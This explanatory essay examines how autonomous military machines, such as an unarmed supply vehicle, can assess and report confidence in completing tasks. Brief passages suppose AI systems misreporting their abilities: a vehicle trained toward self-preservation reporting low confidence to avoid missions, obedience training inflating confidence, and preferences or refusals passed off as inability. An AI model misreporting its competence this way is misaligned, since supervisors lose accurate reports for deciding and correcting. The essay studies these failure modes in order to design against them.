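How much a machine can learn about its own workings depends on its design. If a planner lists its routes and their probabilities, an assessor can check each step, but a large neural network may be almost as opaque as a brain. Design also affects whether encouragement can change a machine's stated confidence. A route planner does not use encouragement in its calculation, but a language model takes text as input, so a supervisor who told it that it could surely succeed might change what it writes about its chances.

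Fear affects the driver's assessment and her driving. Bandura observed that people who dwell on their own ineptitude can make themselves more anxious than the situation alone would. The driver's report of a poor chance may also reflect her wish to stay alive as well as the state of the road. The vehicle has only a penalty for capture, set by its designers. A larger penalty makes it choose safer routes but doesn't change its estimate for any given route. A person cannot simply switch fear off, but a machine can in principle calculate a chance without fear because the calculation doesn't require it. Designers also decide whether the machine acts to preserve itself. If they rewarded a vehicle mainly for staying intact and let it learn what to report, it might learn to report low confidence and stay at the gate.

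Pride and the opinions of others also affect people's self-confidence. A driver may lose her unit's respect by admitting doubt, or gain it by boasting, at least until she fails. An automated route planner has no reputation to protect, but its developers will create a similar pressure if they train it on people's ratings of its reports and the raters prefer confident ones.

Bandura considered other people's experience a less dependable guide than one's own, because it requires comparing oneself with people who may be different. This reason largely doesn't apply to identical machines. If 50 copies of the vehicle make four trips each, every copy can draw on a record of 200 trips.

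But copies also share their mistakes. Suppose each of ten human drivers has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to notice that a bridge is unsafe. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. For ten copies that use the same map and software, it may still be 10 per cent, so a supervisor who receives ten matching reports may learn no more than from one. An assessment can in principle be copied exactly, but how alike the vehicles remain depends on their wear, their sensors and whether each goes on learning by itself.

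The typical errors of humans and machines are fairly similar. A planner that leaves out mud and washed-out bridges will predict too narrow a range of arrival times. This closely resembles human overprecision, though the cause is a gap in the model. A machine will not overplace itself unless it compares itself with others. Tiredness and mood distort only the driver's judgement, but she may also feel uneasy about a road without knowing why. The planner has no equivalent unless its designers have given it a test for unfamiliar conditions.

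### Whether raising confidence helps

Commanders and coaches encourage people because they expect confidence to improve results. Arguably, nobody should do the same for machines. A person's self-confidence is partly a cause of their success, so raising it above what the evidence supports can help. Raising a machine's confidence this way cannot help, because its estimate need not affect the thing it estimates.

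Suppose a cadet's chance of finishing a hard march is 30 per cent plus half the chance she gives herself. If she gives herself 20 per cent, her real chance is 40 per cent. If she gives herself 60 per cent, her real chance is also 60 per cent, and this is the only accurate estimate she can make. An instructor who convinces her that her chance is 90 per cent makes her overconfident by 15 points, but also raises her real chance to 75 per cent. A vehicle with a 60 per cent chance of completing a fixed route has that same chance whatever figure it displays.

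*Seasickness as a self-fulfilling prophecy* (1995) directly tested whether raising people's confidence without evidence can help them. Researchers randomly assigned 25 naval cadets in the Israel Defense Forces to two groups. They told one group that they were unlikely to get seasick and that, if they did, it was unlikely to affect their performance. After a five-day training cruise, those cadets reported less seasickness than the others, and training officers who did not know which cadets had heard the message rated them as better performers. Because the assignment was random, the message was not based on the cadets' actual resistance to seasickness, so they benefited from confidence that had no evidence behind it. However, 25 cadets is a very small sample, and seasickness may respond to expectation more than navigation or gunnery would.

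Scott, Patrey and colleagues, writing about military training, repeat Bandura's stronger claim that self-efficacy predicts performance better than past performance does. Even if this is true, it would not show that self-efficacy affects performance. A driver knows about her sprained wrist and last week's extra practice, which her record doesn't include, so her belief in her ability could predict her results well without affecting them.

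Some of the evidence against a large effect comes from Bandura's own paper. In the better studies, false readings suggesting that phobic patients were calm had little or no effect on their fearful behaviour. Bandura thought persuasion could help people who also received practical aids, because they would try harder than people who received only the aids. Persuasion without the means to succeed would probably lead to failures that discredited the persuader and further lowered the person's self-efficacy.

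*(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) tested whether people are right to value optimism. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business that optimism seemed to help persistence but did not necessarily help performance as much as people would expect. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, participants judged fairly accurately how much weight several cues deserved, but greatly overestimated the power of optimism.

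*A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception* cites a study in which silencing the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, lowered monkeys' confidence without changing their performance. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, had a similar result in another study, although a third suggested that the same neural signals support both choice and confidence. These experiments don't rule out a causal effect of confidence on longer tasks. Confidence in a single quick choice comes too late to improve that choice, but on a march or a five-day cruise, belief has time to affect effort. The premise about people therefore holds in a modest form, for tasks that depend on effort and persistence and that the person has the skills to do.

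The claim that raising a machine's confidence cannot help it is too strong. A vehicle's estimate of its chances does not change how its motors run, but it may determine what the vehicle attempts and how long it keeps trying. The vehicle that asks for help because its simulations give it a 62 per cent chance, short of its 80 per cent threshold, would set out if someone added 20 points to the estimate. It would then arrive on 62 per cent of such trips. Similarly, if a vehicle meets a blocked road and each detour has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting through, trying five detours raises its chance of passing to 67 per cent. An inflated estimate that kept it trying would make it more likely to succeed, much as Bandura says of people.

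In both cases, however, the fault is in the rule that turns the estimate into action. A threshold of 80 per cent makes sense if losing the vehicle is four times as bad as a delivery is good, because the expected gain and loss balance at that probability. If a loss and a delivery matter equally, the threshold should be 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold would send the vehicle out, as the inflated estimate did, but the supervisor would still have an accurate figure for deciding whether to split the load. Israelsen and colleagues allow for such an adjustment in their convoy problem, where the supervisor can switch the vehicle between a very cautious stance and one that aggressively seeks the exit. A person's belief, effort and fear are harder to adjust separately, which is why encouragement is useful for people but not for a well-designed planner.

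In some machines, as in people, confidence may affect performance. If a language model writes that it probably can't do a task, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues from, and it may give up sooner. Its stated confidence would then partly determine whether it succeeds, and its developers might have no separate threshold to adjust.

### Overconfidence in contests

Overconfidence could also pay without making anyone try harder. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model in which two individuals meet over a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that one takes it at no cost. If both claim it, each pays a cost c and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gains anything. An individual's expected payoff is

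E(f) = p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O·r,

where p_W, p_L and p_O are its chances of winning a conflict, losing one, and taking the prize unopposed.

Each individual claims the prize if it believes itself stronger. Its estimate of its own strength has a fixed bias k, which is positive if it is overconfident and negative if it is underconfident. Its estimate of its rival's strength is off by ε, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose an individual has strength 50 and ε is 10. A rival of strength 45 will look like 55 half the time, and if the individual judges itself accurately, it will then give up a prize it would have won. An individual that overrates itself by 10 never makes this mistake. It will also claim some prizes from stronger rivals and get them if those rivals are too cautious. But it will also enter, and be harmed by, some conflicts that it loses.

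When the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of conflict, the only stable population consists of individuals who overrate themselves by exactly ε. Between a third and one and a half times the cost, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and an accurate population can also be stable if the errors are small. Below a third, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors that follow a bell curve. In that case, the population switched from underconfidence to overconfidence when the prize was worth about 0.7 times the cost, and accurate self-knowledge was stable only at that point. If winning a conflict costs a fifth as much as losing one, the switch to overconfidence comes when the prize is worth 0.45 times the loser's cost. Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a larger bias in either direction.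 These results do not depend on bluffing, because rivals cannot see each other's confidence.

Accurate individuals do badly here largely because they compare only strengths and never consider what the prize is worth or what a conflict would cost. Overconfidence makes up for the missing calculation. Suppose a machine that can do this calculation faces a prize worth 10 and a conflict that costs 2. It correctly expects its rival to back down half the time, and it gives itself a 30 per cent chance of winning if the rival does not. Its expected payoff from claiming is half of 10, plus half of (0.3 × 10 − 2), or 5.5. It should claim the prize, even though it believes it would probably lose a fight. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge the point in their supplement, where they show that the overconfident rule makes individuals act as if they had weighed the expected payoffs. They suggest that evolution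 may have favoured the bias as a less demanding or faster short cut.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, make the same distinction with a smoke alarm, which manufacturers set to go off too often because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. The alarm has a low threshold but no false belief about fires. They argue that animals needed skewed beliefs as well, because brains have limited information and processing power and because natural selection can only build on what already exists. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, judge such proposals incomplete. They distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes, hold that only the beliefs can be optimal, and think a better theory may require studying the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Jefferson disputes the evolutionary account for people,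 arguing that it is hard to reconcile with the data on unrealistic optimism and that some evidence goes against it.

People may not always need the false belief either. *Evolving beliefs* discusses the philosopher Keith Frankish's suggestion that positive illusions may be policies people choose to adopt, so they would be ways of acting rather than mistaken beliefs. Designers can give a machine such a policy explicitly and keep its estimate accurate.

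The case for overconfidence could still carry over to machines in two situations. A small onboard computer may not have time to weigh every possible gain and loss, and a crude bias might beat a calculation it cannot finish. Training could also produce the bias unintentionally. Johnson and Fowler apply their model to any replicating entity and mention trial and error and imitation as ways overconfidence can spread. If developers test many versions of a drone in contests over landing sites, keep the winners, and give the drones no way to account for a site's value, they may end up with drones that overrate themselves. Those drones would win more sites, but their reports of their own abilities would mislead a supervisor.

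The supply run does not meet the model's conditions, because the vehicle's high rating of itself does not make the patrol back down, and the vehicle gains nothing by claiming a road the patrol already holds. An overconfident vehicle would run into the patrol more often on that task.

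## What military service adds to the concept

The supply vehicle and the doughnut truck face almost the same driving problem, but the supply vehicle belongs to an army. Its supervisor can knowingly send it into danger, and the people hunting it can study how it works. In their paper for the 2015 symposium, Kennedy, Sibley and Coyne argued that both autonomy and self-confidence mean something different in the military, and they used the indoctrination of recruits as a model for the machine.

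A soldier's autonomy is narrower than that of a civilian, who decides for herself what to do. Under what Western armies call mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. A driver under such an order can change roads without asking, but she can't decide that the outpost doesn't need medicine. The supply vehicle has about the same freedom.

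Military service makes self-knowledge more important. People who choose their own tasks can get by with a vague idea of their limits, because they can stay well inside them. Someone else chooses a soldier's tasks and may not know her limits, so she needs to know when an order would take her past them.

### The recruit analogy

Indoctrination here means teaching an institution's values and habits along with its skills. In *Joining the Ranks*, McGurk, Cotting and colleagues (2013) examine its role in turning civilians into service members. Veterans For Peace UK, in a hostile summary of their chapter, describes the process as stripping recruits of their identity, conditioning them to obey all orders and giving them a new identity. Even allowing for its hostility, the summary suggests that basic training can change much more than recruits' skills.

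Set out as an argument, the comparison with machines runs roughly as follows:

1. Recruits learn what they can do, measured against standards that the army sets.
2. They learn to rely on their equipment, their unit and their commander.
3. They learn to act within orders, on tasks they did not choose.
4. A military machine also works on tasks it did not choose, to other people's standards, and depends on equipment and units outside itself.
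5. Its self-confidence should therefore cover the same things as a trained soldier's, and a similar process should form it.

The premise about reliance on others adds the most. Suppose the vehicle has a 90 per cent chance of driving the route correctly, the road sensors have a 90 per cent chance of working, and there is a 95 per cent chance that someone at the outpost will open the barrier. If the delivery needs all three and they are independent, its chance of success is 77 per cent. The standard definition already counts the sensors and the barrier as uncertainty about the world, but an engineer who tested only the vehicle could easily report 90 per cent. A soldier who has trained with her unit knows how often its radios fail, and the vehicle similarly needs a record of its partners' reliability as well as its own.

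The analogy with soldiers is less helpful for deciding how engineers should produce self-confidence in machines. Armies build recruits' confidence partly so that they will act despite fear. A route planner has no fear to overcome, so morale-building has no useful counterpart in its design.

Recruits also arrive with habits and loyalties that the army wants to change, whereas designers write a route planner from scratch. A commercial language model that a military adapts is more like a recruit. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Earlier training gives such a model habits, including ways of expressing confidence that suited civilian users, and the army has to find out which of them persist when the model plans supply runs.

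Training for obedience can damage self-assessment in both people and machines. A soldier who doubts that a bridge will hold her truck can say so and still drive across if her commander insists. The commander wants her to obey the order, but loses a warning if she also changes her opinion of the bridge to match it. If developers reward a machine whenever it accepts an order and never check how the task turned out, the machine may learn to report high confidence on every order. Developers would do better to compare its reports with results and train its response to orders separately.

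The recruit and the machine differ more sharply in accountability. An army can punish a soldier who lies about her readiness, but punishing a vehicle achieves nothing. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official says responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On that view, the supervisor remains responsible even when a vehicle reports 95 per cent confidence, though the report affects what the supervisor could reasonably have known. If the vehicle reported 30 per cent and the supervisor sent it for no good reason, the supervisor is probably at fault. If it reported 95 per cent on a road where vehicles of its type usually fail, investigators should ask who tested the self-assessment and who approved it.

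Certification also works differently for machines. A person's licence can cover many conditions she was never tested in, and a driver posted to a new country usually keeps hers. A machine's success in one setting is weaker evidence that it will succeed in another, and a software update can suddenly change its abilities. To address this, a Department of Defense directive requires another review of an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

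### "I cannot", "I may not" and "I would rather not"

Machine self-confidence concerns only whether the vehicle can carry out an order. If the supervisor orders it to take the northern road, it might reply "I cannot" because the bridge is out. It might also reply "I may not" because commanders have closed the road to military traffic, or "I would rather not" because the road wears out its tyres, but those replies are about permission and preference rather than ability.

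Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz worked out a scheme for such replies in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), which they presented in the same series of AAAI symposia. Before their robot accepts a directive, it checks five conditions:

- whether it knows how to do the task;
- whether it is physically able to do it;
- whether it can do it now, given its other goals;
- whether its role obliges it to do what this person asks;
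- whether the action would break a rule.

None of the five conditions concerns the robot's preferences. Failing a condition on knowledge, ability or timing amounts to "I cannot", and failing one on role or rules amounts to "I may not".

In one demonstration, a person tells a small robot standing on a table to walk forward. The robot replies that it cannot, because there is no support ahead. When the person promises to catch it, it walks. Its legs worked all along and it refused only because the step was unsafe, so a supervisor who heard just "cannot" might have sent it for repair.

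The supervisor needs to know which reply the vehicle is giving, because each calls for a different response. If the vehicle has a low chance of getting through, the supervisor can wait, lighten the load, or accept the risk because the wounded will die without the medicine. Low self-confidence is then advice that the supervisor can overrule. If the order is forbidden, accepting more risk does not make it permissible. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, even if they are certain they could carry it out.

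A preference against a task has no proper place in a machine under orders, but it can appear in the machine's reports as inability. If the designers deduct points for tyre wear and the vehicle computes its confidence from its expected total score, it will report low confidence on rough roads that it could drive well. The supervisor can detect this by asking separately for the chance of arrival. If that chance is 90 per cent and the reported confidence is low, something other than ability is lowering the report.

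Who may write the rules behind "I may not" is also unsettled. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. An agency adapting a commercial model that declines some military tasks would have to decide whether those refusals conflict with this policy. If the refusals were worded as claims of inability, testers would also underestimate the model's competence.

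### What an enemy changes

Bad weather and an enemy can both stop the vehicle, but an enemy can also study its habits, strike where the harm will be greatest, and tamper with the evidence the vehicle uses to estimate its chances of success.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the patrol is on the northern road. The sensor there detects a patrol nine times in ten and never gives a false alarm. If the sensor is silent, the chance that the patrol is there falls to 9 per cent by Bayes' rule. But suppose that, if the patrol is there, there is a 40 per cent chance that it has disabled the sensor first. Silence then leaves a 32 per cent chance that the patrol is on the road. If the patrol would certainly have disabled the sensor, silence is no evidence and the chance stays at 50 per cent. The vehicle receives the same data in each case, so its confidence depends on what its designers assumed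 about the enemy.

A good record can also mislead the vehicle. Suppose an enemy patrol can watch only one of two roads, and the vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the watched road and a 90 per cent chance by the other. It has taken the northern road on fifty quiet mornings, so its record there is excellent, but the patrol's leader has had fifty chances to notice. Once the patrol moves to that road, the vehicle's chance of arriving there falls to 10 per cent. If it instead chose its road each morning by a coin toss that the enemy couldn't predict, its chance would be 50 per cent wherever the patrol waited. That is far lower than its record suggests, but the enemy couldn't reduce it by studying the vehicle's past choices.

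An enemy who captures one vehicle can test decoys on its software as often as they like, and one that fools it will probably fool every vehicle running the same version. Fifty vehicles that all reported 95 per cent confidence might then fail in the same week.

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that today's uncrewed systems share one critical weakness, which is that they depend on a continuous link to an operator. If terrain, distance or electronic warfare such as jamming cuts the link, most fall out of the sky or drift off course. CSIS also judges that nobody has yet fielded a platform that is autonomous from end to end.

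A supply vehicle that plans for itself can keep going without a radio link, but its supervisor no longer receives its reports. The supervisor therefore has to decide before departure what the vehicle should do if its confidence drops while it is out of contact. An enemy may exploit whatever rule the supervisor chooses. If the vehicle turns back whenever it loses the link, one cheap jammer can stop every delivery. If it always continues, the enemy can jam the radio and then block the road, and nobody can warn the vehicle.

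Losing contact can also be evidence about the enemy. If the radio usually works on a stretch of road and suddenly goes dead, someone nearby may be jamming it, and the vehicle should lower its estimate. The vehicle has no reason to do so if hills block the signal there on every trip.

Testing gives only limited protection. If a machine completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one run in a hundred. This holds only if later runs resemble the tests, and an enemy has reason to make them different. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, while its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. The 300 runs are evidence of reliability, but they show little about robustness unless the testers also varied the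 conditions in ways the designers had not planned for.

People disagree about how much testing should come before use. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, because an incident could make the United States lose access to bases or airspace abroad. One confident mistake in the wrong place could be enough. CSIS argues against such caution in general, saying that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while others deliberate. It proposes experimenting in training exercises, which would meet part of Gallego's concern if the exercises included a team free to invent tricks that the designers had never heard of.

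### Lawful conduct as part of the task

The delivery is not a success if the vehicle runs over a villager on the way. The competency standard, which is the result or behaviour that people count as doing the task well enough, includes lawful conduct, so the machine's self-confidence has to account for it. If the vehicle has a 90 per cent chance of arriving within the hour but only an 80 per cent chance of doing so lawfully, its confidence in the task should be based on the 80 per cent.

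For armed machines, a legal rule covers uncertainty about whether a person is a civilian. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. The treaty doesn't define doubt as a percentage. When Britain ratified it, it stated that it understood the rule to cover substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

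Output confidence is a poor measure of such doubt. Suppose 1,000 people pass a checkpoint and 20 of them are fighters. A program that correctly labels 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians will label 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters, so only 28 per cent of the people with that label are fighters. An operator who took the label to be 95 per cent certain would have little doubt that these people were fighters, although most of them would be civilians.

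A weapon's inability can make an action unlawful. If it cannot tell fighters from civilians at a checkpoint, the law prohibits it from attacking the people it has labelled. Its self-assessment only describes whether it can make that distinction.

A machine that relies on old records can be wrong without registering any doubt. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A machine could match such a building to its record perfectly and compute a very high confidence, because the mistake is in the record. To have a chance of raising doubt, its self-assessment would have to allow for the record's age, as Draper's question about stale information suggests.

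Designers also have to choose how a planner accounts for the law. Suppose they deduct 1,000 points for harming a civilian and add 1,000 for a delivery. The planner will accept a 10 per cent chance of harming someone whenever this raises the chance of delivery by more than 10 percentage points. The designers could instead make the planner discard every route whose chance of harm exceeds a fixed limit and choose among the rest. No route has zero chance of harm, so a person still has to set the limit and take responsibility for it.

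### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rule for a weapon that cannot act as intended is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Then Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the January 2023 version replaced it. In June 2026, the White House memorandum gave the Secretary of War, a title the defense secretary now also uses, 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and there appears to have been no public announcement of a new version by early December. It is therefore uncertain whether the 2023 text, the latest known to be public, is still in force.

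Under the 2023 text, testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The people who approve the weapon are the ones who must have this confidence. The Department of Defense does not require the weapon to calculate or report confidence of its own.

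Parts of the rule would nevertheless be hard to meet without some self-assessment. A weapon has to predict its own performance if it must stop when it won't be able to finish in the time left, or if it may operate only in weather in which its camera can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Simpler limits don't require this. A weapon needs only a clock to stop after ten minutes, and only its position and a map to stay within a valley.

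The stop rule also depends on the weapon detecting the problem. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A weapon that has mistaken a decoy for a tank may compute high confidence, in which case the rule will not stop it. This is one reason the directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. If the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon cannot obtain more input, so the rule requires it to end the engagement.

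Under the department's directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text is less strict. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator to approve each target. Such a weapon's own check on whether it can act as intended may be the last check before it fires.

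The directive doesn't cover the unarmed supply vehicle, but its supervisor could adopt the same rule. If the vehicle predicted that it couldn't arrive within the hour by a permitted road, it would have to stop somewhere safe or ask for new instructions.

### Confidence that stays open to correction

Charles Bevan, a British Army major, argues in *What Is the Difference Between Confidence and Arrogance*, an essay in the Australian Army Journal, that confidence and arrogance differ in how people regulate them, not in how strong they are. A confident commander remains open to correction, while an arrogant one explains away whatever doesn't fit. Bevan wrote the essay for a staff course, so it isn't official doctrine.

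In his account, sound confidence depends on self-efficacy, humility about what one knows, and what he calls a feedback architecture, the arrangements that bring accurate information and dissent to the commander. He compares two generals. William Slim, who took over the 14th Army in Burma in 1943 after severe setbacks, examined his own early mistakes, visited his units and encouraged unwelcome reports. Douglas MacArthur trusted his intuition more after his success at Inchon in Korea in 1950. Warnings that China would intervene were then reframed to fit his expectations, and his staff learned that contradicting him was risky.

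Two generals whose results are already known cannot establish a general law, and Bevan concedes that his framework needs testing in exercises. But his distinction is useful for machines because it can be stated exactly. Suppose two vehicles are almost equally confident that the patrol is not on the northern road. The first gives a 1 per cent chance that it is there, while the second has a model in which the patrol never goes there. Both then receive independent sensor reports, each ten times as likely if the patrol is there as if it isn't. The first vehicle raises its estimate to 9 per cent after one report, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. The second vehicle's estimate stays at zero after any number of reports, because ten times zero is zero, so it cannot learn that it was wrong.

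Bevan recommends brief, routine checks of assumptions, including pre-mortems, in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and ask why. Before departure, a vehicle's software could similarly assume that the trip had failed and search for the most likely cause. Bevan also observes that commanders may have the least capacity for reflection when it matters most, because stress and urgency use it up. Planning software does not feel stress, but in an ambush it may have two seconds to search for a route where it had two minutes at the depot, and its confidence in the route should reflect the shorter search.

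Feedback is harder to get from vehicles that never come back. Bevan warns that commanders can mistake their subordinates' silence for agreement, and a fleet's records can produce a similar mistake. Suppose the enemy captures 20 vehicles on 100 supply runs, and 75 of the 80 that return delivered on time. If the software learns only from the vehicles that return, it will estimate a success rate of 94 per cent, when the true rate is 75 per cent. To correct the estimate, someone at the depot has to record the 20 missing vehicles as failures.

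## How self-confidence can be represented and computed

Before the supply vehicle can report its chances of success, its software needs a way to represent them. Researchers have tried tables of expert ratings, single scores, lists of things that could go wrong, and ongoing checks of a machine's assumptions. If the vehicle stores only a single score, it cannot later show the supervisor why that score is low.

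### Early methods

In the first version of the idea, Hutchins and colleagues gave an uncrewed vehicle a set of indicators for its sensors and planners. Experts supplied the values, and the computer only looked up the right one in a table and displayed it. For the supply vehicle, such a table might list confidence in the camera as high in daylight, medium at dusk and low in fog.

A table of expert ratings can include weaknesses that the vehicle's own models leave out, and looking up a value takes almost no computing. But the table grows quickly as conditions are added. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, six road surfaces and three levels of enemy activity make 360 combinations, and the experts may have to rate them all again after a software update. The table also has no entry for situations the experts did not think of.

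Matthew Aitken (2016), of the University of Colorado Boulder, had the machine calculate a score itself. The machine simulates the task many times and compares the total reward from each run with the lowest total its user would accept. The score ranges from −1 (a complete lack of confidence) to 1 (complete confidence), and it changes when the roads change, without input from an expert. However, as Israelsen and colleagues explain, Aitken assumed that the machine's model of the task was perfect, that its rewards matched the user's wishes, that it had found the best possible plan and that it had encountered the task before. The score therefore measured only how hard the task was for a machine that met all four conditions.

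Ugur Kuter and Christopher Miller, in a paper for the 2015 symposium, instead based self-confidence on how well a plan would survive events that could defeat it. Their software searches for such events, then tries to repair the plan for each one. The machine's confidence is higher when the software finds repairs for more of these events. For example, if the supply vehicle's plan is to cross a bridge, the software might test the plan with the bridge gone and look for a ford that still gets the vehicle to the outpost in time.

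Unlike a single score, this method can show the supervisor which breakdown has no repair. But it covers only events in its knowledge base, and Israelsen and colleagues object that it therefore suits only well-understood tasks and surroundings. Counting repairs can also mislead, because a plan with repairs for eight out of ten breakdowns may fail more often than one with repairs for only the other two, if the eight are rare and the two happen every week.

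Zagorecki and colleagues measured how surprising incoming evidence was to judge how well a Bayesian network, a model that links events by probabilities, fitted the case at hand. The "surprise index" they used usually adds up the probabilities of every outcome that is no more likely than the one observed. Suppose the supply vehicle's model covers two road sensors. It gives a 70 per cent chance that neither detects traffic, 15 per cent that only the first does, 10 per cent that only the second does, and 5 per cent that both do. If only the second detects traffic, the index is 10 plus 5, or 15 per cent. If both do, it is 5 per cent. A low index means that the observed outcome was unlikely according to the model.

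With 20 such sensors there are more than a million combinations, so the exact sum soon becomes slow to compute, and Zagorecki and colleagues proposed an approximation. A more basic limitation is that the index measures how well observations match the model, not whether they help the task. A patrol may stop the vehicle even if the model predicted it, and an unexpectedly empty road helps the vehicle. The index is more useful as a trigger. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a machine could monitor it during a task and repeat the slower calculation of its chances of success only when the index falls.

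### Checking the designers' assumptions

A machine can also check directly whether its designers' assumptions still hold. Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed a method for this in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Designers list the assumptions behind the machine's software and write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each one they can test. In one example, the maze-mapping software assumes that the camera image is recent and has little noise, that the robot is blue and its charger red, and that nothing else in the maze has those colours.

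Designers will miss some assumptions, so the method adds progress checkers, which measure quantities such as average speed and the share of the distance covered. If the supply vehicle has travelled for half an hour and is only a quarter of the way there, something is wrong even if every listed assumption appears to hold.

The results of all the checks form a list of numbers that the software updates as the task goes on. For the alignment checks, it blends 70 per cent of the newest reading with 30 per cent of the running value, so that one noisy reading counts for less. It then predicts the total time for the task as

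predicted time = t + C × η,

where t is the time already spent, C is the planner's estimate of the time remaining if all its assumptions hold, and η is a correction. To find η, the software searches its records of past runs for the moments when the checks looked most like they do now. For each of these it knows how long the rest of the run took compared with the planner's estimate. It gives more weight to closer matches.

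Suppose the supply vehicle has been travelling for 20 minutes and its planner predicts 25 more. In the closest past cases, the rest of the trip took 1.2 times as long as planned (weight 0.5), 1.5 times (weight 0.3) or twice as long (weight 0.2). The predicted totals are 50, 57.5 and 70 minutes. Only the last exceeds the one-hour limit, so the vehicle calculates an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time.

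Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot driving to its charger, a robot in a maze where moves sometimes went astray, and a real robot arm arranging nine coloured blocks on a table. For the driving robot, they ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes while adding camera noise, distorting the image, slowing the wheels or making them pull to one side. Runs with more violated assumptions per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 across the mazes. This is good evidence that the assumptions they checked mattered, but weaker evidence that designers can find the ones that matter, because the researchers chose which faults to introduce. They wrote no checker for the camera's position, so the method could have detected a displaced camera only indirectly.

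The method's main weakness for the supervisor at the gate is that, before departure, it can test little more than the vehicle's sensors, its motors and some features of its surroundings. Checks on the software's output, such as whether the planned route keeps changing length, need the machine to be running, and progress checks need it to be moving. The method also needs records of past runs in which similar things went wrong.

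### Tasks as Markov decision processes

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which Aitken, Israelsen, Ahmed and others developed at Boulder, starts from the way many machines already plan. It divides self-confidence into factors, each of which concerns a different part of the machine's decision-making. The full version applies to machines that treat their task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

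- S is the set of states, or situations the machine can be in. For the supply vehicle, a state might give its own position and the patrol's.
- A is the set of actions, such as going straight on, turning left or right, going back, or waiting.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state, such as a gain for reaching the outpost and a loss for capture.

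"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the machine got there. This assumption fails if a patrol remembers which road the vehicle took yesterday, unless the designers include that road in the state.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The planner, which researchers in this field call a solver, looks for the policy with the highest value:

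V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here E means the average over everything that might happen from state s onwards, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1,000 ten steps from now counts as about 599.

Value iteration is guaranteed to find the best policy, but it has to go through every state and action repeatedly. On a network of 45 junctions, one vehicle and one patrol can occupy 2,025 combinations of positions, and a second patrol raises the number to 91,125. Monte Carlo tree search, one of the most popular shortcuts for larger problems, simulates many possible sequences of moves from the present state and concentrates on the promising ones. It can be stopped at any time and still give an answer, which is usually better the longer it runs.

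If the vehicle cannot see the patrol, it has to plan with probabilities for the patrol's position, which makes the process "partially observable" and the calculation harder. Most of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations use the simpler version, in which the vehicle knows its own position and the patrol's. They argue that the same scores apply to the partially observable version, because computing them requires only simulated results, not a particular kind of planner. But the scores would still leave out errors in what the machine perceives.

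### Five factors and their standards

Each factor compares something the machine predicts or observes with a competency standard, and a wider margin above the standard gives a higher score. Israelsen and colleagues took the idea from engineering, where designers are more confident in a bridge that can carry well over its expected load and less confident when the load is uncertain.

| Factor | What it assesses | Standard | Method so far |
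|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the states and rewards match what the supervisor wants | Sufficient agreement with the supervisor's preferences | Proposals only |
| Model validity | Whether the machine's model predicts what it observes | An acceptable fit between the two | Tests for some kinds of model |
| Solver quality | Whether the planner finds good enough policies | Results of a trusted planner | Worked out |
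| Expected outcome | Whether the policy is likely to give acceptable results | The worst result the supervisor would accept | Worked out |
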